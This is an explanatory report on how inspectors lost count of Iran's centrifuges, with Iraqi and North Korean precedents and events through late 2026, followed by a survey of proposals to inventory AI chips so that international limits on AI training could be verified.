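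Even traces of uranium don't always settle a dispute, but they allowed inspectors to reopen one after more than 20 years. Inspectors have no comparable test for rotor tubes. If Iran made 500 tubes in an ordinary industrial building in 2023 and then moved them, inspectors might find some carbon-fibre dust. But many factories use carbon fibre, and the dust would not show how many tubes Iran had made. A hidden centrifuge becomes easier to detect only once Iran puts uranium into it, and then only if inspectors find the building.

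### Iraq's missiles

Iraq in the 1990s is a closer precedent, because inspectors there had to count manufactured objects. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify the missile, chemical and biological disarmament, and asked the IAEA to verify the nuclear part.

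Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. UNSCOM knew the number from the supplier, so it did not have to rely on Iraq for it. Iraq had fired many of them, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of others. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed dozens more without keeping proper evidence. Inspectors dug up the remains, identified engines and other parts, and compared them with Iraqi documents. By 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819.

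That is a remarkable result for objects that a government had blown up and buried. UNSCOM did much worse with Iraqi-made missiles, for which inspectors had no foreign sales record to check against. When they left in December 1998, after more than seven years, they still could not account for seven of these missiles or for all the parts that Iraq could have used to make more.

Iran's centrifuges are much more like the Iraqi-made missiles than like the Scuds, because Iran makes them itself and no foreign government has a record of how many there should be.

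UNSCOM also showed that checking raw materials can work. Its inspectors learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, in 1988. This was far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used, and inspectors could not find a large part of it. In July 1995, after months of questions, Iraq admitted producing biological warfare agents. It admitted more, and handed over a large collection of documents, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in August. The missing growth medium was enough for inspectors to prove that Iraq's story was false, but they needed Iraqi documents and admissions to learn what Iraq had made.

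The Iraqi case shows that weapons can be unaccounted for without being hidden. Many governments suspected that Iraq was still hiding the weapons UNSCOM couldn't account for. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991. Iraq had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons, which made its denials very hard to believe. If Iran has thrown away its broken rotors, a truthful account of them could be just as hard to believe.

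### North Korea's fuel rods

North Korea's actions were more like removing the cameras. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Plutonium contains an isotope that slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified it. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors therefore knew the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it left out.

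North Korea said that nearly all the fuel in the reactor at Yongbyon was the original fuel from 1986. Inspectors thought they could test this by measuring the fuel rods' radiation. If North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel during a long shutdown in 1989, the rods would have spent less time in the reactor, and their radiation would differ. A rod's radiation also depends on where it sat in the reactor, so inspectors needed to select several hundred of the roughly 8,000 rods and record their positions as they came out.

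In May 1994, North Korea began to unload the reactor without letting the inspectors do this. It worked quickly and mixed up the rods. In early June, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the agency had lost its chance to reconstruct the reactor's history in this way. Inspectors later watched over the rods for years, but nobody could tell where each one had been in the reactor, so inspectors could not determine from measurements how much plutonium North Korea had made.

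North Korea destroyed eight years of accumulated evidence in only a few weeks. Under a deal with the United States that October, it froze the reactor, and inspectors put off the full investigation of its past until much later. The deal collapsed before they could carry it out. American intelligence agencies had estimated that North Korea might have enough undeclared plutonium for one or two bombs, and inspectors never confirmed or ruled this out.

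Iran's rotors could present the same difficulty. Inspectors might one day measure thousands of them and still not know when Iran made them or how many others it made on the same machines. The deal with North Korea does show, though, that governments can agree to monitor current activity before they have settled what happened earlier.

### Starting a new count

For Iran, a new count would begin with a date. Iran would stop making rotor tubes and bellows, and declare every workshop, production machine and centrifuge part it had. Inspectors would count and number the parts, and install cameras before production restarted. They would also need Iran to keep every broken rotor, and they would need to see the recordings. From then on, the bookkeeping would work again for everything Iran had declared:

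*true stock = counted stock + anything Iran hid before the count*

Suppose inspectors counted 2,000 centrifuges and thought Iran might have hidden up to 3,000 more. Over the next year, cameras recorded Iran making parts for 500 centrifuges, and inspectors examined the remains of 100 that had broken. The inspectors would then know that the declared stock was 2,400. They would still not know how many more Iran had hidden, if any, but that number would not have grown unless Iran had a workshop they didn't know about.

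A new baseline would be useful even if inspectors never established how many centrifuges Iran had made earlier. It would be worth starting before they had finished with the old recordings and paperwork, since each month of delay could add to what they had to reconstruct. Once governments had accepted the new count, though, Iran might have little reason to help account for its earlier production. Governments could hold back some sanctions relief until Iran handed over its old records, but they would have to decide how good the records had to be.

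Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told Reuters in 2025 that it might take months to piece together a baseline. That seems plausible for a count of declared machines, but very optimistic for a full account of the past, given how long that took in South Africa and Iraq. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought the account might stay incomplete even if inspectors tried, and asked whether the United States could accept that.

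Inspectors have not been able to start building a new baseline. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges, although its board asked for that information in November 2025. A year after that request, Iran said that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack it. The agency urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" and said it could send inspectors back at short notice. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September, but it runs on Russian fuel and has no centrifuges.

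## How much the missing centrifuge count matters

Just before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors could see more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's enrichment halls, but they did not know how many others Iran had. One view is that even a small uncounted stock could supply a secret enrichment plant, though nobody has publicly shown that Iran diverted any centrifuges. The opposing view is that governments could tolerate the missing count because centrifuges are useless without uranium, and inspectors were still checking Iran's enriched uranium. The strikes ended those checks, so the missing count now matters much more.

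### Why a small stock could be enough

Grossi warned in June 2022 that Iran could divert new centrifuges to unknown locations. The Institute for Science and International Security had already warned, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), that advanced centrifuges would be a greater threat than IR-1s in a secret plant. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) reports that in June 2024 France, Germany and the United Kingdom said the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

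After the strikes, Iran Watch, the research project that published Voûte and Lincy's study, estimated what secret plants of different sizes could do. The smallest would hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the largest about 3,000, roughly the number Iran planned for Fordow when it was building that plant in secret. Each centrifuge takes up about one square metre, so 1,000 would fit on two and a half basketball courts.

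By Iran Watch's figures, Iran added about 13,300 advanced centrifuges to its declared plants between February 2021 and May 2025. A small secret plant with a thousand machines would hold less than 8 per cent of that number. To rule out even one such plant, inspectors would need to know Iran's production to within that margin, and an estimate based on carbon fibre or factory paperwork could easily be off by more. If Iran had made 10 per cent more centrifuges than it installed, for example, it would have more than 1,300 spares. Iran Watch assumed the 10 per cent for illustration and had no evidence that Iran had kept back that many.

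In the three to four weeks without cameras that the IAEA thought it might tolerate in 2022, Iran could have made only about half the centrifuges for a small plant, even at 580 a month, the faster of the two rates estimated earlier. At that rate, it would have needed less than two months to make all of them. At the slower rate reported for Karaj, it would have needed about a year and a half and would have had to hide every machine it made. The cameras were gone from all the workshops for 11 months and from most for three years.

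A secret plant would also be harder to bomb. According to Iran Watch, American intelligence agencies have long considered secret sites the main nuclear weapon threat from Iran, because Iran would be less likely to be detected and attacked there. Iran could split its centrifuges between two small plants, so that one could keep running if an enemy found the other.

### Why the uranium mattered more

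Even a large hidden stock of centrifuges can't enrich anything without uranium. Until June 2025, inspectors could regularly visit the plants that made enriched uranium, and their figures for how much Iran had were very good. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

The type of uranium a secret plant starts with largely determines how long it would take to enrich enough for five weapons. The table gives Iran Watch's estimates in round numbers. These are theoretical minimums that exclude the time needed to build the plant, install the centrifuges and make the weapons. The last column shows, for comparison, what inspectors could check before the strikes.

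| Uranium Iran starts with | About 1,000 centrifuges | About 3,000 centrifuges | What inspectors might have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched to 60% | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | Uranium missing at the next check |
| Enriched to 5% | 15 months | 5 months | Uranium missing, long before Iran finished |
| Natural | More than 4 years | 16 months | Possibly nothing missing, but more sites and more time in which to discover them |

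The number of hidden centrifuges affected how much warning inspectors could get from checking Iran's enriched uranium. Iran would have had to take the uranium from stores that inspectors visited. IAEA guidelines say inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to an Associated Press story of 13 November 2026. If Iran had moved the uranium to a plant with 1,000 centrifuges, inspectors would probably have found it missing before the plant finished enriching it. A plant with 3,000 could in theory have finished between two monthly checks, if Iran had built it in advance and everything had worked the first time.

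The argument for tolerating the gap is weakest on natural uranium. The cameras that inspectors removed in June 2022 had also recorded Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate, and the IAEA lost track of that material too. Iran could in principle have supplied a secret plant with uranium that inspectors had never accounted for.

This would have been a difficult way to make a bomb. Iran would have needed another secret plant to turn the concentrate into gas, and years to enrich it. Iran Watch assumes that each extra day brings some risk of an informant or a mistake, and thinks this route could carry a high risk of eventual detection. The June 2025 strikes also showed how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the nuclear programme, so Iran could not have been confident of keeping two plants secret for years.

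Before the strikes, Iran also had little need for a secret plant if it only wanted to make weapon-grade uranium quickly. Its declared plants already had thousands of advanced centrifuges and a supply of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Shortly before the strikes, Reuters reported that the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb had "all but evaporated". Another thousand centrifuges would have increased Iran's total by about 5 per cent. Hiding them would mainly have given them a chance of surviving an attack on the known plants.

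A complete count would not have removed the danger either. A European official told Reuters that Iran could rebuild its enrichment programme within a few months even after shutting it down entirely. That is a good reason to keep watching the workshops, but it makes the exact number of centrifuges on a given day less important.

On this evidence, the missing centrifuge count was tolerable before June 2025, but only while inspectors could keep checking the enriched uranium. Governments could not rely on those checks continuing, because Iran had already ended all the monitoring it considered voluntary.

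### Whether Iran diverted any centrifuges

The IAEA has not reported that Iran diverted centrifuges to a secret plant, and neither Iran Watch nor the Institute for Science and International Security offers evidence that it did. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), the Institute declined to estimate how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium after the strikes. It wrote that an estimate would require "unsubstantiated speculation" about matters such as whether Iran still had working centrifuges that it had made but never installed.

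The IR-6 centrifuges that arrived at Fordow in June 2024 came from a stock that inspectors couldn't count. But Iran announced them beforehand and took them to a plant that inspectors visited, so their arrival isn't evidence that Iran meant to use the stock secretly.

The lack of evidence for a hidden store of unused centrifuges is only mildly reassuring. Inspectors had no way to search for one, so they could easily have missed it. Israeli intelligence had a better chance of finding one, but Israel might have reasons not to publish what it knows.

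### What the strikes destroyed

The strikes hit buildings at Karaj, the Tehran Research Centre and Esfahan, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had destroyed Iran's ability to make gas centrifuges. The institute may be right about the workshops outsiders knew of, but there are several reasons to doubt that these were all of Iran's capacity.

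Iran moved the rotor-making machines from Karaj to an underground workshop at Natanz in 2022, so the two Karaj buildings that the attacks destroyed may have contained nothing important. The IAEA saw signs of direct hits on the underground enrichment halls at Natanz, so the strikes may well have destroyed the workshop there, although the IAEA did not list it among the damaged workshops. In August 2023, Iran also refused to allow cameras at another workshop. The IAEA did not publish that workshop's location, so outsiders can't tell whether the strikes hit it.

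It's also unclear how many of the installed centrifuges Iran could repair. The Institute wrote that the attacks destroyed or disabled all of them. Iran Watch notes that nearly 4,000 advanced machines were installed but not running. A sudden loss of power is much less likely to damage a centrifuge that isn't spinning, so Iran might be able to salvage some of these. The two assessments are compatible, because a disabled centrifuge can still be repairable.

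For the machines that Iran had never installed, the calculation is simple but nobody has the numbers:

*surviving centrifuges = centrifuges that existed − centrifuges destroyed*

If the IAEA had still been counting these centrifuges before the strikes, it would have known the maximum number that could have survived, though not how many the bombs destroyed. If there had been 800 uninstalled machines, for example, no more than 800 could have survived. Without a count, the IAEA can't set that limit, even with very good information about the damage.

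A hidden stock would also make up a much larger share of Iran's remaining centrifuges. A thousand spare centrifuges would have been a minor addition when Iran had more than 20,000 others, but if the Institute is right about the damage, a thousand could now be most of its working machines.

### Losing track of the uranium too

In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear material, including the highly enriched uranium. It did not say that this loss was permanent, as it had said about the centrifuges. Inspectors could still find and measure the uranium if Iran gave them access, although they might have to dig some of it out of bombed buildings.

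Iran may not have moved the uranium far. As of September 2025, the Institute had seen no indications that Iran had moved any outside its three main nuclear sites. In March 2026, Grossi said the IAEA believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Esfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But both judgements were made from outside the sites, and inspectors have not checked the uranium itself.

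That removes the best answer to the secret-plant argument. Before the strikes, inspectors could expect to notice if Iran took uranium for a hidden plant. By mid-November 2026, they had gone 17 months without a check. A plant with 1,000 centrifuges might need only six weeks to enrich the 60 per cent uranium further.

This doesn't mean Iran has such a plant. Iran and the IAEA both say Iran has not enriched uranium since the strikes, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). The agency can't confirm this inside the plants, but restarting enrichment would be difficult. Iran has lost senior scientists and most of its air defences, and would have to assume Israel was watching.

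### The Isfahan enrichment plant

Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is one place where it could feed unverified uranium into uncounted centrifuges. In a letter dated 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it "intends to establish" the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, and offered to let inspectors examine the plant's design information on site. The attacks began the next day, before inspectors could visit.

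The wording suggests the plant was unfinished. The Institute thinks Iran had built parts of it inside the mountain complex at the main Esfahan nuclear site, but had probably not installed any centrifuges. American strikes destroyed all three tunnel entrances. Iran has since reopened at least one, but in September 2025 the plant did not look ready to operate.

Diplomats also told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Esfahan tunnels, though one senior diplomat said its whereabouts and status were still unknown. Grossi thinks much of the highly enriched uranium is in those tunnels.

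In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the designs. The agency did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material. Iran declared the plant, but inspectors know little more about it than they would about a secret one. The IAEA has a much stronger legal claim to enter the plant than it ever had to enter a rotor workshop, because its safeguards agreement with Iran covers enrichment plants.

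### The June 2026 accord

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Strikes in the war that followed also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), so earlier estimates of what survived may now be too high.

On 10 June the IAEA's board demanded access for inspectors and an account of the uranium, but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). A week later the United States and Iran agreed on an interim accord. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the version that an American official read to reporters, in which both governments promised to end the war and not to threaten or use force against each other. Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium, and the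 two sides had 60 days to negotiate a broader agreement.

Diluting the uranium would have made the missing centrifuges much less dangerous. If Iran had diluted the 60 per cent material to 5 per cent, for example, a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges would have needed at least 15 months instead of six weeks. Inspectors would have gained that time without finding any hidden centrifuges, but they would have had to be sure that Iran had diluted all of the uranium.

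The two governments disagreed about access within days. The American vice president, JD Vance, said inspectors would visit the bombed sites. On 23 June Iran's foreign ministry said no visits were scheduled. Grossi pointed out the next day that the accord placed work on the nuclear material under IAEA supervision. "Obviously, to do that, we will have to inspect," he told reporters in Japan. He called the exact timing "important, but not essential". By mid-November inspections had not begun at the bombed sites.

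### Inspections under threat of attack

On 9 September the board went further and voted to report Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran denied any non-compliance and said it had refused access because of the American and Israeli attacks. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) quotes Iran as calling the demand for normal inspections during continuous aggression "irrational".

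In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while President Trump was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. The Associated Press reported on 13 November that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learned confidential. Iran said it would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed.

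Iran has a real security concern about giving a full account of its surviving centrifuges and uranium, because the account would have to include their locations, which would be useful to anyone planning another attack. Threats would also breach the promise in the June accord, if the American official read it out accurately.

But Iran's refusal is much harder to justify for uranium than for centrifuge parts, because a treaty obliges it to account for its nuclear material. Inspectors also spent four days at the Bushehr power station in September, so the threats have not made every inspection impossible. Refusing access may not make Iran safer either, because enemies that can't tell whether it is building a secret plant may attack in case it is.

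The United States and Iran did not seem close to a settlement. Trump had said there was no need for a nuclear deal, and Iranian officials were rejecting proposals to send the enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026). At another meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

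## How an inventory of AI chips would work

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Several proposals for gathering that evidence start with an inventory of AI chips, which does not yet exist. Like the IAEA's count of rotor tubes, the inventory would need a baseline and a record of every later change.

### Why the proposals count chips

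Training a model means adjusting its internal settings over and over until it performs well. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A large training run needs so many that developers spread it over thousands of AI chips. The time it takes is roughly:

*time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each chip)*

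In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) used this relationship to decide which chips a treaty should cover. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. With some exceptions, their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in good conditions. Sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the limit, and 1,000 would take about 12 days.

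Leading models need far more than that. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The same 16 chips would need 40 years to train it. Inspectors can therefore mostly ignore people who own a few chips and focus on those who own hundreds or thousands.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers what inspectors could count instead of chips, but electricity has too many other uses, and code and data are easy to hide because they take up little space. Inspectors could also search for data centres, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be less reliable. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips, and a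 developer could split a training run between several small ones. With a complete chip inventory, inspectors would at least know how many chips a hidden data centre could contain.

Very few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Belfield compares this with the trade in nuclear equipment, where each item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This advantage for inspectors may not last, because China is building its own supply chain and they could not monitor Chinese factories without China's consent.

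Even a perfect inventory wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An inventory mainly helps with the second, by making it hard to assemble a large cluster (a group of chips networked to work together) in secret. Inspectors would need other methods, such as re-running part of a declared training run, to find out whether a company was misusing its declared chips.

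### From the factory to destruction

The four proposals differ, but together they describe the whole life of a tracked chip.

The record would begin at the factory. Chipmakers print many processors on one silicon wafer, cut them apart, test them and package the good ones with memory. The draft treaty would require monitoring of all these stages and of memory production. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, inventory audits and interviews with staff. Inspectors would have to track rejects as well as finished chips, because a factory could otherwise report good chips as faulty and sell them secretly. Where monitoring wasn't possible, the treaty would halt production of AI chips.

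Each chip would then need an identity that is harder to copy than a serial number, which anyone can put on another chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secret key stored inside the chip, or a "physical unclonable function", which works like a fingerprint based on tiny differences between chips. If the chip had a key, an inspector could send it a random number, and the chip would use the key to sign that number. The inspector could then check the signature against the factory's record. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because the number changes each time.

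This works only while the key stays secret. Anyone who extracted it could load it into a cheap device that passed as the chip, and run the real chip somewhere else. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart could not tell how well Nvidia had protected it. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke similar hardware, a certified Intel security module, in 2020.

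The draft treaty would require at least 14 days' notice before the owner sold or moved the chip. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. For a sale abroad, both governments would coordinate the route and the handover. Belfield proposes making the last recorded holder responsible if the chip disappears, which would give every company in the chain a reason to check its customers.

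The chip would end up at a declared site. The draft treaty applies to any "covered chip cluster", a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count. Each government would give the technical body a register of the location, type and number of chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger monitored site, but they could keep ownership and use the chips remotely.

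Inspectors could then visit and check a random sample. If a share *f* of the registered chips has gone missing and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one gap is about:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that some were missing. If the company had moved only ten, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre capable of training a leading model needs so many chips.

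But a sample from the owner's register can test only whether its entries are correct, because inspectors would never draw a chip that the owner had left off. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by following random samples of chips from manufacture onward. Inspectors could pick 300 chips from the factory's production records and ask where each one is now. This would also test whether the register is complete, as long as the inspectors knew about every chip the factory had made.

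Between visits, cameras and guarded exits could show whether anyone had removed chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way for chips to help prove their location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. This is precise enough to detect some smuggling across continents, but not to identify the building the chip is in. The method would also fail if someone had copied the key the chip used to sign replies.

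AI chips usually last only a few years. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction. Nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. These rules would stop an owner from writing off working chips as broken, which Iran could do with centrifuges.

### Where the four designs differ

| Design | First step | Later checks | Timing |
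|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Governments find, register and consolidate existing clusters | Factory monitoring, notice of transfers, inspections, supervised destruction | Inventory within 120 days of the treaty taking effect |
| Baker and colleagues | Inspectors choose random samples of chips at manufacture | Inspections until destruction, possibly with cameras and hard-to-copy identities | No fixed timetable |
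| Scher and Thiergart | Countries declare their data centres and inspectors count the chips | Registry, cameras, factory monitoring, then location checks built into chips | Registry in under a year, secure built-in checks in at least two |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Companies report chip transfers to a registry | Chain of custody with random audits, then security features in new chips | Phases without fixed dates |

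The draft treaty is the only one of the four with rules for every stage of a chip's life. It is also the most politically demanding. The United States and China would lead it together, and each could veto decisions by the technical body. According to the draft, neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it.

Belfield's plan would be easier to start. He thinks a basic registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The plan builds on American export controls and needs the active support of only a few chip-producing allies. In the last phase, they would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that didn't accept international safeguards on AI. He modelled this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on nuclear exports.

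Belfield also lists three drawbacks. Countries cut off from chips would have more reason to smuggle them, make their own or find ways to train models with fewer. Some governments would resent a system that denied them chips other countries could have. China might see the agreement as hostile, although he points out that export controls already cut it off from advanced chips and that the agreement would offer a way to get them.

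Scher and Thiergart compare many methods instead of proposing one treaty. They rate a registry and physical inspections as highly feasible, but they assume governments would act with the kind of urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates. The main difficulty with inspections is political, because governments would have to let foreigners into their data centres.

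Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to operations that use thousands of chips for several months. This would spare small companies and universities from inspection, but inspectors might not be able to tell a small violation from ordinary error by sampling. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around most of the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. They would therefore combine these methods with whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

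A list of chip locations could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But those two countries could deter an attack, which many countries with data centres could not do alone.

### Finding the chips already sold

Monitoring factories would not account for chips that left them years ago. Baker and colleagues call existing chips a challenge and suggest only that inspectors could perhaps verify retroactively where many of them are and who owns them. Scher and Thiergart expect a first count to be difficult, because millions of chips already exist and, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

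The draft treaty has the most detailed plan for finding AI chips. It would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break the training limit soonest.

| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach the training limit | When the authors expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
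| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Within 2 years |

Inspectors would reach all but the very largest clusters before a banned training run could finish. The very largest could finish one within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those clusters are.

The last row conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline for governments to find and register every covered cluster. If the smallest clusters take up to two years to find, many governments would miss the deadline without trying to hide anything, and inspectors would struggle to tell them from those that were cheating. Separate deadlines for different cluster sizes, which the paper also discusses, would be more realistic but would give a dishonest government longer to hide its small clusters.

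The search methods depend heavily on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts with its supporting equipment, as much as a small city, and satellites can see the power lines. One proposal is to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. To find a cluster that small, police and inspectors would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, payments to owners who came forward, informants and sting operations.

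Belfield's argument implies that old chips matter less. He writes that new generations arrive so quickly that a stockpile soon becomes outdated and a company has to keep buying to compete. Scher and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips are a shrinking share of the total.

Which view is right depends on the purpose of the count. Governments that wanted to stop a rival from matching the newest models could worry less about five-year-old chips. But the draft treaty sets a fixed limit on training, and 1,000 old H100s that still worked would reach it in 12 days, however good newer chips were. A treaty of that kind has to include old chips in its baseline.

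The limit on cluster size may not stay adequate either, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in two years 16 chips could do what takes 144 today. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller clusters. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty would also ban some AI research, though that ban would probably be harder to enforce than a chip count.

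By the paper's own account, consolidation would also fall short if a government deliberately undermined the search in its own country. Detecting this would depend on foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

### How many chips there are

Estimates of the number of AI chips depend on which chips are counted. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the "low millions" in 2024. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, of which only about 500,000 were H100s. They also cite a forecast of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024. If a treaty didn't define an AI chip precisely, two governments could honestly report very different totals.

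These figures are now far too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is more powerful.

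At a steady 2.5-fold growth, most of the computing power ever sold would be recent:

*share sold in the past year = 1 − (1 ÷ 2.5) = 60 per cent*

That would help inspectors, because sellers should still have good records of last year's sales. It would also mean the total grew by about a third during the draft treaty's 120-day inventory. Inspectors would need to start monitoring factories before they began counting the old stock, or they could miss chips made in between.

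Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. A year earlier, Belfield had written that most assessments found relatively little diversion. The later estimate is more worrying, but its tenfold range shows how little anyone outside the smuggling networks knows. A single cluster of even 100,000 of these chips could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in under three hours. The treaty would not require anyone to register the chips if they were kept in separate groups of 16.

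Front companies can also hide who owns the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A count at TSMC's factories would have included those chips, but the ownership record would have been wrong from the first sale. Inspectors would have found the error only by checking who had the chips.

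### What the law requires now

No treaty requires countries to count their AI chips, and no national law appears to require a full inventory. The United States came closest with a 2023 executive order that required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American export controls still restrict sales of advanced chips to China and other countries, but they don't create a continuous record of where each chip goes.

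Congress has been considering a narrower form of tracking. In May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies such as Nvidia build location-verification technology into their chips before exporting them, Nellis reported for Reuters. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

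The bill's location requirement would apply within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further measures, including ways to prevent tampering and verify what chips are doing, and could later require some of them. According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, the bill's definition of location verification includes physical checks as well as software, so companies might be able to comply without redesigning their chips.

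Supporters argue that tracking could make exports easier. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that tracking could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Some industry groups have worried that it would hurt American sales abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. As of the latest reports, the full House had not voted and the Senate version was at an early stage.

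Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has gone further in the Senate, which passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House would still need to pass it. The bill would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, which could help investigators find smuggled chips, but it doesn't require anyone to track chips.

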